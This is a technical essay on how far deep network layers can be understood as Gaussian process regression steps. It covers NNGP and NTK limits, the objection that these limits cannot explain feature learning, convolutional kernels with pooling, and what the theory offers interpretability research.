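# Neural network layers as Gaussian process regression steps: what holds, what fails and what it offers interpretability

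## Gaussian process regression, network layers and the claims that connect them

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for predicting an unknown value from known examples. The user chooses a measure of similarity between inputs. For any new input, the method returns a prediction, which depends most on the examples similar to that input, and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. A deep neural network instead passes the input through a sequence of layers with weights learned in training, and inspecting those weights rarely shows why the network produced a given output.

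Since the 1990s, researchers have proved a series of results that connect neural networks to Gaussian process regression. No single theorem establishes that a deep network is a stack of Gaussian process regressions, one per layer. That claim combines several results about different objects (a random network, a trained network and a single layer processing its input), and the conditions that make one result exact can make another false. Distinguishing these results requires a few definitions.

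### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. It is fully determined by a mean function, usually set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. If the covariance is high, knowing the value at x narrows down the value at x′, so the kernel acts as a measure of similarity between inputs.

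The kernel encodes nearly all the assumptions, because it alone determines which functions are plausible before any data are used. *A visual exploration of Gaussian Processes and Infinite Neural Networks*, a tutorial with code, illustrates this by drawing random functions under different kernels. Under the radial basis function kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), similarity falls off with squared distance at a rate set by the length ℓ, and the functions are smooth. If the kernel uses plain distance instead, they are jagged, like the path of a particle in a fluid.

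### Conditioning on examples

Suppose there are n training inputs, and each label is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise. Conditioning the process on those labels gives another Gaussian at any new input x∗. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance are:

posterior mean = k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

posterior variance = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗

The symbols stand for the following.

- y is the column of the n training labels.
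- K is the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs.
- k∗ is the column of n kernel values between the new input and each training input, and ᵀ turns the column into a row.
- k∗∗ is the kernel value of the new input with itself, which is the variance there before any data arrive.
- σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of K.
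- ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse.

Take one training point with label y = 2. Let the prior variance be 1 at both points, the noise variance 0.25, and the similarity between the training point and the test point 0.8. Every matrix shrinks to a single number: K + σ²I is 1.25, k∗ is 0.8 and k∗∗ is 1. The posterior mean is 0.8 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.28. The posterior variance is 1 − 0.8² / 1.25 = 0.488. One example has moved the prediction from 0 to 1.28 and removed about half of the initial uncertainty. (The 0.488 concerns the underlying function. A forecast of the next noisy measurement has to add the noise back, which gives 0.738.)

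If the similarity in the example is changed to 0, the training point has no influence and the prediction returns to the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. The same happens for any test input far from all the data if the kernel decays with distance. Adding a second training point at the same input as the first, also with label 2, raises the total weight on the labels only from 0.64 to 0.71, or about 0.36 per point, and the mean only to 1.42. The increase is small because the matrix inverse discounts examples that repeat one another.

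With the kernel and noise level fixed, the training labels affect the mean but not the variance. If the training label were 200 instead of 2, the mean would be 128 and the variance would still be 0.488. The error bar therefore measures how well the training inputs cover the new input. It does not reflect wrong or contradictory labels, and a poorly chosen kernel makes it unreliable.

### A layer and its Gram matrix

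A standard network layer applies a linear map to its input and then a nonlinearity to each resulting number. In a tutorial, RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research institute, works through the smallest complete case, a network whose input is a single number x. Each of D hidden neurons computes β + ωx with its own β and ω, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative results to zero. The output is a weighted sum of the D activations plus a constant. Convolutional layers, common in image models, apply one small linear map at every position of the image. Many networks with convolutional layers also use pooling, which replaces a patch of neighbouring activations with their average or maximum.

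Each of n inputs to a network produces a list of activations at a given layer. The layer's Gram matrix is the n × n table of inner products between these lists, often divided by the number of neurons. It has the form of a kernel matrix and shows which inputs the layer represents similarly. Applying the same rotation to every list leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so it preserves the relative arrangement of the inputs but not the identity of individual neurons.

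The link to regression is easiest to see at the last layer. Suppose the layer below has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for a training input and (0.8, 0.6) for a test input. Each activation vector has inner product 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other, the same numbers as in the worked example. If we fit the output weights to the label 2 by least squares, with a penalty of 0.25 times the squared length of the weight vector, the best weights are (1.6, 0). The prediction at the test input is then 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, which agrees with the Gaussian process prediction. *A visual exploration* derives the general result that penalised linear regression on a set of features gives the same prediction as Gaussian process regression whose kernel is the inner product of those features.

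*Kernel Flows* (2018) can describe the last layer of any network as regression with a kernel defined by the weights of all the earlier layers. The description is exact when the loss is squared error and the output layer is penalised and fully optimised. It doesn't cover the hidden layers, which have no labels of their own to regress on. Most of what is not understood about networks is in those layers.

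### What interpretability wants from the comparison

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network from its internals. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren describe the aim as understanding robustly why a network makes a particular decision. For an auditor, that means knowing what each layer represents, why the network made a given prediction, and when not to trust it. *Introducing PIRAMID*, which presents a research programme that brings physics to interpretability, sets a higher standard and calls for "high-confidence, faithful statements" about a model's internal computations. It warns that methods tied to today's empirical probes may fail after fine-tuning, or once a model has learned a hidden strategy. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) also calls for bounds on whatever an explanation discards as noise.

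A Gaussian process prediction looks like a good answer to all this. It is an explicit sum over training examples, so anyone can list the examples that contributed most and their weights. Its error bar widens away from the data, and its kernel defines which inputs count as similar. Domingos makes the strongest version of the claim in *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, arguing that the weights of any model trained by gradient descent are a superposition of the training examples, which is supposed to make the model interpretable.

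That last step needs more justification. A sum over a million examples is explicit but long, and pointing to a training example with similarity 0.8 doesn't explain a prediction unless we can also explain why the similarity is 0.8. Distance explains it if the kernel is a radial basis function, but if six layers of a trained network produced the number, the kernel needs as much explaining as the network did.

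Interpretability researchers and theorists also use "feature" differently, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains. Interpretability researchers use it for a direction or component inside the network that corresponds to a human concept, though the term generally lacks a precise definition. Theorists say that a network learns features when a certain kernel changes during training, which is precise but "offers limited interpretability". *PIRAMID progress and plans* similarly objects that most existing theory describes feature learning through the predictor or through kernels that summarise input-output behaviour. It calls for theory that describes the hidden layers themselves, including how neurons covary and whether a few neurons or many carry a representation. A Gram matrix can show that a layer groups certain inputs together, but not which neurons are responsible.

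Dmitry and Lauren reasonably reply, in defence of theory, that every interpretation rests on an idealised model that people understand, and that it succeeds if the real network behaves enough like that model. The Gaussian process is one such model, and its use to an auditor depends on which of the claims based on it hold for the network being audited.

### Four claims

People often run together four statements about networks and Gaussian processes.

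- (a) Random networks are distributed as a Gaussian process: draw the weights of a very wide network at random, many times over, and the resulting functions follow one.
- (b) A trained network predicts as one Gaussian process regression would, given the same training set.
- (c) Each layer's forward pass, the computation it performs on an input, yields the posterior mean of a Gaussian process.
- (d) Each layer has a kernel that training has fitted to the task.

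The argument for (a) is the central limit theorem. The output of a wide network adds up contributions from many neurons with independent random weights, and such a sum tends to a Gaussian. In RBC Borealis's small network, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs is a constant plus a multiple of the expected product of a hidden neuron's activations at those inputs, so the kernel is the hidden layer's expected Gram matrix, up to scale and a constant. Radford Neal proved the result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other cases, including convolutional networks as the number of channels grows and attention networks as the number of heads grows. These results describe a population of untrained networks, whereas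 an auditor has a single trained network.

Claim (b) concerns training. According to Sutherland's *Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024), a very wide network that is initialised appropriately and trained to minimise squared error with a small learning rate becomes equivalent to kernel regression with a kernel that the architecture defines. Two different kernels can play this role, and they are easy to confuse. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel is the covariance from claim (a). The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs with respect to all the weights, and it describes how a training step on one input changes the output at the other. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) distinguishes the NNGP kernel, which characterises the prior at initialisation, from the NTK, which governs the linearised training dynamics.

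Whether the NNGP or the NTK applies depends on the training procedure. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, obtain the NNGP from Bayesian training, which corresponds to running noisy gradient descent until the weights settle into a stable distribution. Noise-free gradient descent leads to the NTK. For the noisy case, *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) bounds the gap between a finite-width transformer and its NNGP predictor. The bound assumes full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and added white noise, and it covers only single-token predictions with squared error in place of the usual classification loss. This setup is quite different from how language models are normally trained.

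Linearised gradient descent from one starting point produces a single function, so its predictions have no variance. To get a variance, *Faithful Uncertainties* places a Gaussian prior on how far the weights move and then conditions on the data. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but it is an addition to gradient descent.

For (c), the algebraic question is whether there is a kernel and a set of observations whose posterior mean is exactly the function computed by a layer with particular weights. A posterior mean is a weighted sum of terms k(x∗, xᵢ), one per example, and a hidden layer followed by a linear map is a weighted sum of neuron responses. They coincide if each neuron's response equals the kernel evaluated against some fixed reference point. Real layers do not store training examples, so constructions of this type use inducing variables, a small set of quantities that stand in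 for the data. An auditor could use a match to interpret the layer's arithmetic. The match would hold for badly chosen weights as well as good ones, because the algebra does not depend on training. Matching the mean also does not by itself determine the variance.

Half of (d) is trivial, because every layer of every network has a Gram matrix, including layers full of random weights. The substantive half is the fitting. A simple test of it is to retrain on the same inputs with different labels and check whether the hidden layer's Gram matrix changes. It does not change in the NNGP limit, which Helias and colleagues describe as one where the internal representations do not depend on the training target. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) finds the same limitation in the NTK limit, where the kernel stays at its initial value and so cannot capture feature learning.

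So the usual proof of (b) works in a limit where (d) fails. Whether (d) fails depends on how one takes the limit. *generalization and infinite width*, a forum post on a paper about when very wide networks generalise, compares two ways. Under standard scaling, the hidden layers stay frozen as the width grows, and all learning from the labels happens in one linear regression at the end. Under mean-field scaling, which regularises the weights more strongly, the hidden layers adapt to the labels. Both limits have infinite width, so knowing that a network is "effectively infinitely wide" is not enough to conclude whether its layers have learned anything.

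Several theories describe how the fitting in (d) might proceed. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), each layer selects features that correlate with the labels and are simple as measured by the previous layer's kernel. A random nonlinear layer on top of the selected features then defines the next kernel. Mainali (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, explains a smaller case that Rubin and collaborators solved, a Bayesian network with two trainable layers and a target that depends on a single direction in input space. The hidden weights begin with no preferred direction. At a sharp transition, some of them align with the direction the target depends on, and their covariance matrix gains a term that encodes it. The learned structure can be read from the weights in this case, though the task has only one direction to find.

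Dmitry and Lauren think it makes no sense to ask which regime a real network is in, since the regimes exist only at infinite width. Particular phenomena in a finite network can still resemble one regime or the other. Dmitry and Lauren describe MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as in some sense a Gaussian-process-like problem.

### Assembling the stack

In the full stacked picture, a layer receives a representation from the layer below, compares inputs with a kernel that training has fitted to the task, computes a Gaussian process posterior mean with that kernel, and passes the result on through a nonlinearity and perhaps a pooling step. The fitted kernel is claim (d) and the posterior mean is claim (c). Confidence that Gaussian processes are relevant at all comes mostly from claims (a) and (b), but the standard limits for those claims leave the hidden layers unfitted.

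Ben-David and Ringel (2019), in *The role of a layer in deep neural networks*, come nearest to a layer-by-layer version. They reason that if each layer has a clear role, it should be possible to train the layers separately, each with its own loss function specifying which representations of the data are good at that depth. They derive their account from a correspondence between Gaussian processes and networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. This is a strong form of claim (d), with an explicit target for every layer.

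A stack of layers can be modelled as a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input of the next. The lecture *Structure of Priors* derives this model from an ordinary network. It writes the network with vectors z₁, z₂ and z₃ between the nonlinear hidden layers, then replaces each hidden layer with a Gaussian process, so that z₂ = f₂(z₁), z₃ = f₃(z₂), and so on. This amounts to making the hidden layers infinitely wide while scaling down their outputs. The composed function is generally not a Gaussian process, since a Gaussian function of a random Gaussian input need not be Gaussian, and the regression formulas above do not apply to the stack as a whole.

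*Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (2014) recommends deep Gaussian processes for analysis because they abstract away some details of finite networks. But it also shows that in the standard architecture, the representation loses capacity as layers are added, until only one degree of freedom remains. Connecting the original input to every layer avoids this. A stack of untrained Gaussian processes is therefore not necessarily a good model of a deep network, and training or architecture has to make up for the lost capacity.

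The vectors between the hidden layers must also have finite dimension. If their dimension grows without limit too, the randomness within each layer averages out and the stack becomes the single Gaussian process of Lee and colleagues, with one fixed kernel from input to output.

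## Random networks of unlimited width

Claim (a) concerns networks that nobody has trained. Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, and draw every weight and bias independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. Its output at an input x is

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))

Here hⱼ(x) is the weighted sum that enters neuron j, φ is the nonlinearity, vⱼ is the neuron's output weight and b is the output bias. No two neurons share a weight, so the N terms of the sum are independent and follow the same distribution. If each output weight has variance σ_w²/N, the variance of the sum stays finite as N grows. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) then approaches a Gaussian.

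A Gaussian process requires more, because the outputs at any finite set of inputs must be jointly Gaussian. List the outputs at k inputs as a vector. Each neuron adds one random vector of k numbers to the list, these vectors are again independent of each other, and the multivariate central limit theorem gives the joint result. Pairs of different neurons add nothing to the covariance, since their output weights are independent with mean zero. That leaves the kernel

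K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))]

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and E averages over the random weights of a single neuron.

This is the argument of Neal (1994), who also showed that the random functions can be smooth or jagged depending on the nonlinearity and the distribution of the input weights. The theorem requires finite variance, and when Neal drew weights from heavy-tailed distributions, the limit behaved quite differently. The argument proves that a limiting Gaussian process exists but doesn't give a formula for its kernel. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks* (1997), derived the first formulas, for particular nonlinearities and weight distributions, which made it possible to compute predictions from an infinite network.

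### From one hidden layer to many

In the infinite-width limit, a network's outputs are independent of each other, even though they share the same hidden neurons. They are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, which for jointly Gaussian variables implies independence. This independence allows the argument to be repeated for the next layer.

Lee and colleagues proceed by induction. Suppose the sums entering the neurons of one layer are independent draws from a Gaussian process with kernel K_{l−1}. Applying φ to each leaves them independent, so the next layer again adds up many independent terms, and its sums follow a Gaussian process with kernel

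K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

The pair (u, v) is Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_{l−1}(x, x) and K_{l−1}(x′, x′), and covariance K_{l−1}(x, x′). Each step of the recursion uses only these three values from the layer below, however wide that layer is. The recursion starts from K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d, where d is the number of input coordinates.

Lee and colleagues handle a gap in the induction by taking the layer widths to infinity one after another, starting with the first, so that every layer receives inputs that are already exactly Gaussian. In real networks, the layers are finite and of comparable size, so the second layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and its neurons are not independent because they all receive input from the same first-layer neurons. The error could in principle build up across layers faster than increasing the width reduces it.

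Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, closed the gap by letting all the widths grow together. They replaced independence with exchangeability, meaning that reordering the neurons doesn't change their joint distribution, and used a version of the central limit theorem for exchangeable sums. The layers may grow at different rates, as long as they all grow without limit. The nonlinearity must be continuous and satisfy |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m, which stops it from turning Gaussian inputs into heavy-tailed outputs. ReLU and the other common nonlinearities meet these conditions. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) extends the result to architectures that reuse weights.

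Matthews and colleagues also measured how quickly networks approach the limit, by comparing 2,000 random networks with 2,000 draws from the Gaussian process at ten input points. Wider networks matched the Gaussian process more closely, but deeper networks needed more width to match it equally well.

### What depth does to similarity

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, known as the arc-cosine kernel. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two inputs at the previous layer. Then

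K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(K_{l−1}(x, x) K_{l−1}(x′, x′)) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

A standard choice for ReLU networks is σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0. If x = x′, then θ = 0 and the formula gives K_l(x, x) = K_{l−1}(x, x), so the variance is the same at every layer and only the correlation changes. Each layer turns a correlation c into (sin θ + (π − θ)c)/π. Two inputs at right angles have c = 0 and θ = π/2, so their correlation is 1/π, or about 0.318, after one layer. It rises to 0.494 after two layers and 0.605 after three. The table shows the correlations for this pair and for another that starts at 0.9.

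| Hidden layers | Pair starting at 0 | Pair starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.910 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.956 |

Unrelated inputs become similar because ReLU outputs are never negative. Even when two neuron inputs are independent, their outputs share a positive average, which raises their similarity in the kernel at every layer. After ten layers, the difference in correlation between an unrelated pair and a closely related one has shrunk from 0.9 to less than 0.1, and with unlimited depth every correlation tends to 1. When the kernel is equally high for all pairs of inputs, regression can't give more weight to the relevant examples. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy falls towards chance once the remaining differences are too small for the computer's numerical precision.

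With the tanh nonlinearity and large biases, inputs also converge with depth. With large weights, similar inputs grow less correlated until the kernel is nearly the same as for unrelated inputs. The kernel changes slowly with depth near the boundary between these regimes, where Lee and colleagues got their best results. If the nonlinearity has mean zero under a Gaussian, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, use the nearly independent outputs of such networks as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of interpretability.

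In this theory, depth therefore distorts the similarity between inputs in a fixed, known way, determined completely by the architecture, the two variances and the number of layers. The layers do not build up features from edges to shapes to objects.

### Why the labels never reach the hidden layers

The random networks described so far are untrained. Bayesian training conditions them on the labels, but a short proof shows that this cannot change the hidden layers in the infinite-width limit.

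Let G_l be the Gram matrix of hidden layer l, divided by the width. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues observe that once G_l is known, the sums entering the next layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, because each is a combination of known activations with Gaussian weights. A random network of L hidden layers is therefore a chain of matrices:

p(outputs, G₁, …, G_L) = p(G₁ | inputs) · p(G₂ | G₁) ⋯ p(G_L | G_{L−1}) · p(outputs | G_L)

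Each G_l is an average over N neurons that are independent given the previous matrix, so its variance shrinks like 1/N. At infinite width, each of these factors puts all its probability on the single matrix that the recursion gives.

Now condition on the training labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible set of matrices by the probability of the labels under it, and then rescales so that the total is one. Since one set already has probability one, the multiplication and rescaling give back the same set. At large but finite width, a fixed number of labels can shift the matrices only by an amount of order 1/N. (Mean-field scaling avoids this by making the labels' influence grow with the width.)

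Conditioning on the labels changes only the last factor, p(outputs | G_L), and this step is ordinary Gaussian process regression with the kernel K_L. The network therefore performs only one regression, at the output. The hidden layers supply a similarity measure that can be computed without the labels, so inspecting them would reveal nothing about the task.

Matthews and colleagues tested how well the limit describes Bayesian training of small finite networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. On five of six small datasets, the network's predictions closely matched those of the Gaussian process. The sixth dataset, on the resistance of yacht hulls, had the most input variables. There the predictions differed, and the network's were better. Sampling the network was too slow for large problems. It took 44 hours on one dataset of 100 points, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

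### The same result for gradient descent

For gradient descent, the NTK plays the corresponding role. Write Θ(x, x′) for this inner product of gradients at x and x′. If gradient descent on squared error takes very small steps, the output changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

so the error on each training example pulls on x in proportion to their similarity under Θ. This equation holds for any network. Usually Θ changes as the weights move, which makes the equation hard to solve. Under standard scaling the individual weights move less and less as the width grows, and in the limit Θ keeps its initial value throughout training. The equation is then linear. A network whose initial output is zero ends at Θ∗ᵀΘ⁻¹y, where Θ∗ holds the similarities of the new input to the training inputs. That is the Gaussian process mean without noise, and again the kernel was settled before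 training began.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 forum post, uses the kernel's eigenvectors to describe what such a network learns first. For inputs on a line, the eigenvectors look like sine waves, and training fits those with larger eigenvalues sooner. This gives a precise sense in which some functions are simpler for a network than others. The post concludes that this reveals little about alignment so far, because nobody knows how to turn a question such as whether a network is deceptive into one about sine waves.

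### Comparisons with trained networks

Lee and colleagues compared their Gaussian process with fully connected networks trained in the usual way on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ReLU and 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the Gaussian process classified 55.7% of test images correctly and the best trained network 53.1%. On MNIST the figures were 98.75% and 98.64%. Wider trained networks came closer to the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's predicted variance tracked its error when averaged over groups of 100 test images. Lee and colleagues saw no clear advantage in learned representations.

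*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) revised that conclusion with a much larger comparison on CIFAR-10. A plain fully connected network, trained with a small learning rate and no regularisation, reached 46–48% accuracy, against 58.6% for its NNGP. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks with different random starts raised accuracy to 58.1%. So the kernel's lead came mostly from averaging out the variation from random initialisation, which a posterior mean does automatically.

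With better training, networks then outperformed kernels. Single fully connected networks trained with randomly cropped and flipped images, weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping reached 67–69% accuracy, while the best kernel for that architecture, also given altered images, reached 62.4%. Convolutional networks with pooling beat their kernels even without these techniques. Large learning rates and weight decay, both standard practice, break the correspondence even at large width, so the limit is a good description only of wide networks trained without them.

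Even when the accuracies agree, they are weak evidence about how a network works internally. Two methods can both score 55% while classifying different images correctly, or classify the same images correctly by different means.

### The objection that these models cannot learn features

The objection that Gaussian processes do not learn hidden features is as old as the theory. Matthews and colleagues recount that David MacKay raised it in a 2002 textbook and that Neal had made similar comments. Matthews and colleagues' own theorem extended the objection to deep networks, since a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has no learned hierarchy of representations.

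*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this to argue against using either limit to explain deep learning. Trained networks contain neurons that detect curves, grammar or cats. In both limits, the neurons' functions don't change during training, so any such detector would have to be in the random network before training. Networks in either limit should also fail at transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related one from little data.

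In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned the premise, asking why training can't change the neurons in the same way it changes the output. The changes differ in size because each output weight is of order 1/√N. The gradient that reaches a hidden neuron is therefore of that order too, and so is the change in its activation. The output adds up N such changes, each multiplied by a weight of order 1/√N. Training aligns the signs of these products, so their total is of order 1. Wentworth objected that one training step proves little, and the post's author replied that the original NTK paper proves the result for any number of steps. Wentworth accepted the theorem but doubted the interpretation.

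His better argument was that features need not be single neurons. Interpretability researchers often study directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, and small coordinated changes could add up along one of them. The author conceded that some directions do change by an amount of order 1, such as the one to which the output is most sensitive, but argued that almost all others do not. This concession has limited importance because training moves a wide layer's activation vector by a distance of order 1, while the vector's length is of order √N. In the limit, that movement has no effect on a Gram matrix divided by the width. Principal component analysis, Wentworth's proposed tool, would also be unlikely to find it, because the method picks out the directions with the most variation and the unchanged part of the activations dominates.

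The author first said that these networks "cannot" do transfer learning, then weakened the claim to say that they do the least amount possible. Training on the first task moves the starting point for the second, which helps if the tasks are nearly the same. If both tasks involve eyes, the first helps with the second only if eyes affect the output in the same way in both. If the sign of the second task's labels were reversed, training on the first would hurt. Wentworth had found one study of transfer with the NTK, but its networks had first been through ordinary training, so the kernel already contained learned features. The author cited another comparison, in which solving the regression with a finite network's initial NTK lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. After seeing those figures, Wentworth moved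 "moderately" towards the objection.

Other commenters offered different defences. One suggested that a large enough random network might already contain a car detector, since some random networks perform well after pruning, the removal of selected connections. The author replied that pruning is itself a search, and so a kind of training, and that detectors that exist by chance would be too rare among the neurons to affect the kernel much. Another commenter asked whether random initialisation could produce a preference for simple functions without feature learning. The author agreed that functions which occupy a large share of the weight space are simple, but pointed out that the converse is unproven. Some simple functions may occupy almost none of the space, and the regression would need a lot of data to find them.

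A commenter on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* asked a more basic question, whether a theory of generalisation has to explain features at all. On this view, a fixed prior that gave the same predictions as trained networks would be a useful account of how they generalise. That is right for forecasting behaviour but not for interpretability, where the goal is to explain the hidden layers. A model with frozen layers would be wrong about the trained network's hidden layers even if it matched every prediction.

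### Averaging over networks and averaging over inputs

Even if the objection had a complete answer, the theory would not match an auditor's question. Gaussian process theory describes how the output at fixed inputs varies over random weights, whereas an auditor has one network with fixed weights and needs to know how its output varies over inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch from the perspective of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment.

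The example with weight variance 2 shows the difference. Here the network has one hidden layer with as many ReLU neurons as input coordinates, and the inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian. Averaged over networks, the output at every input is zero. A particular network's output, averaged over inputs, is instead Σⱼ vⱼ‖wⱼ‖/√(2π), where wⱼ is the list of weights entering neuron j. This average has variance 2/π (about 0.64) across random networks. The kernel gives that variance correctly, because the variance equals the covariance between the outputs at two unrelated inputs. But the kernel gives only the spread across networks, so finding out whether a particular network averages +1 or −1 requires examining its weights.

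ARC wants to do this for quantities that matter to safety. The target in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is the probability that a model produces a catastrophic output on a given distribution of inputs. Testing random inputs is impractical if catastrophes are rare enough. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but anyone who knows the structure can estimate the three chances separately and multiply them. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate such averages at least as well as sampling does with the same computing time. The explanation would be at most a constant factor longer than the network and need not be understandable to people.

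Wu and colleagues have such an algorithm for random networks. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and carries a summary of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants, which include the means, the covariances, and higher-order terms that are zero for a Gaussian and so measure departures from one. Stopping at the covariances treats each layer's activations as jointly Gaussian, with the randomness coming from the inputs rather than the weights, which are fixed at their actual values. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/N^K. For a fixed depth and small enough errors, the best version reduces computation by a factor of the width compared with sampling. The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities, and the experiments used ReLU.

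With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was larger for rare events. Using the same amount of computation as 5,695 samples, it had a relative error under 30% on events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which 5,695 samples would almost certainly miss. At eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The code is also often slower in practice because nobody has optimised it.

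None of this works on trained networks yet. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the situation to having the base case of a proof by induction without the inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, explains why the finished weights alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour, and a network's weights could in the worst case be like that. The researcher also says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

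## Convolution and pooling

The kernel of a fully connected network compares two images only through the inner product of their pixel lists, so it ignores which pixels are neighbours. Scrambling the pixels of every training and test image in the same way would leave all the inner products, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. Convolutional networks do use information about neighbouring pixels, and two groups derived the matching Gaussian process at about the same time: Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*, and Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*.

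### Covariances between positions

Each channel in a convolutional layer has its own small filter, for example 3 × 3 pixels. In the Gaussian process limit, the number of channels goes to infinity while the image size stays fixed. Different channels have independent random filters, so the central limit theorem applies much as before. But the values within one channel are not independent, because the same filter produced all of them. The Gaussian process therefore needs a covariance for every pair of positions as well as for every pair of images.

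Write K(α, α′) for the covariance between the activations at position α of image x and position α′ of image x′. The next convolution turns it into

σ_b² + σ_w² · (average over β of K(α + β, α′ + β))

where β runs over the offsets inside the filter. The nonlinearity then transforms each entry exactly as in a fully connected network, with the same arc-cosine formula for ReLU. Novak and colleagues proved convergence with the channel counts of all layers growing together, for nonlinearities whose slope grows at most exponentially. Residual networks (ResNets), which add the activations of an earlier layer to those of a later one, fit in easily, because the earlier layer's kernel is simply added to the later one's.

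The limit describes random networks of ordinary size quite well. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues sampled 10,000 random 32-layer ResNets at each of several widths and found a good match to the predicted Gaussian when the first layers had about 100 channels. Typical ResNets have between 64 and 192 channels in those layers.

### How weight sharing drops out

At the top of the network, a grid of activations has to become one number per class. One method is to flatten the grid, giving every position in every channel its own output weight. These weights are independent with mean zero, so in the covariance between the outputs for x and x′, all products of different positions average to zero. With d positions, the kernel is

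k_flat(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d) Σ_α K(α, α)

The same simplification applies to the earlier layers. If α = α′, then α + β = α′ + β, so the same-position covariances in one layer depend only on those in the layer below, and covariances between different positions do not affect the output.

Weight sharing affects the Gaussian process only through the covariances between activations at different positions. A locally connected network has the same small filters but draws separate weights for each position, so these covariances are zero. Its same-position covariances equal those of the convolutional network. Novak and colleagues conclude that without pooling the two networks have the same limit, and therefore make the same predictions from any training set. A convolutional layer is equivariant, meaning that shifting the image shifts its activations by the same amount. Equivariance is a standard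 explanation for the success of convolutional networks, but it has no effect on the predictions in the limit without pooling.

The result is less surprising in terms of functions. Leaving out the bias, a random function from the flattened process has the form

f(x) = (1/√d) Σ_α g_α(x_α)

where x_α is the region of the image that influences position α. The functions g_α are independent draws from one Gaussian process, so a training example that reveals something about g_α in the top left corner reveals nothing about the function in the bottom right. In an ordinary trained network, an edge in the top left corner can change a filter, and the changed filter then applies everywhere. In the infinite limit the labels never reach the filters, so the positions have nothing learned to share.

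### What average pooling restores

Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions and then applies one output weight per channel. The kernel becomes

k_pool(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d²) Σ_α Σ_α′ K(α, α′)

which compares every position in one image with every position in the other. The corresponding random function is f(x) = (1/d) Σ_α g(x_α), with a single function g for all positions. Evidence from one corner now applies to the whole image. (Pooling alone is not enough. In a locally connected network the terms with α ≠ α′ are zero, and average pooling gives the flattened kernel again, up to scale.)

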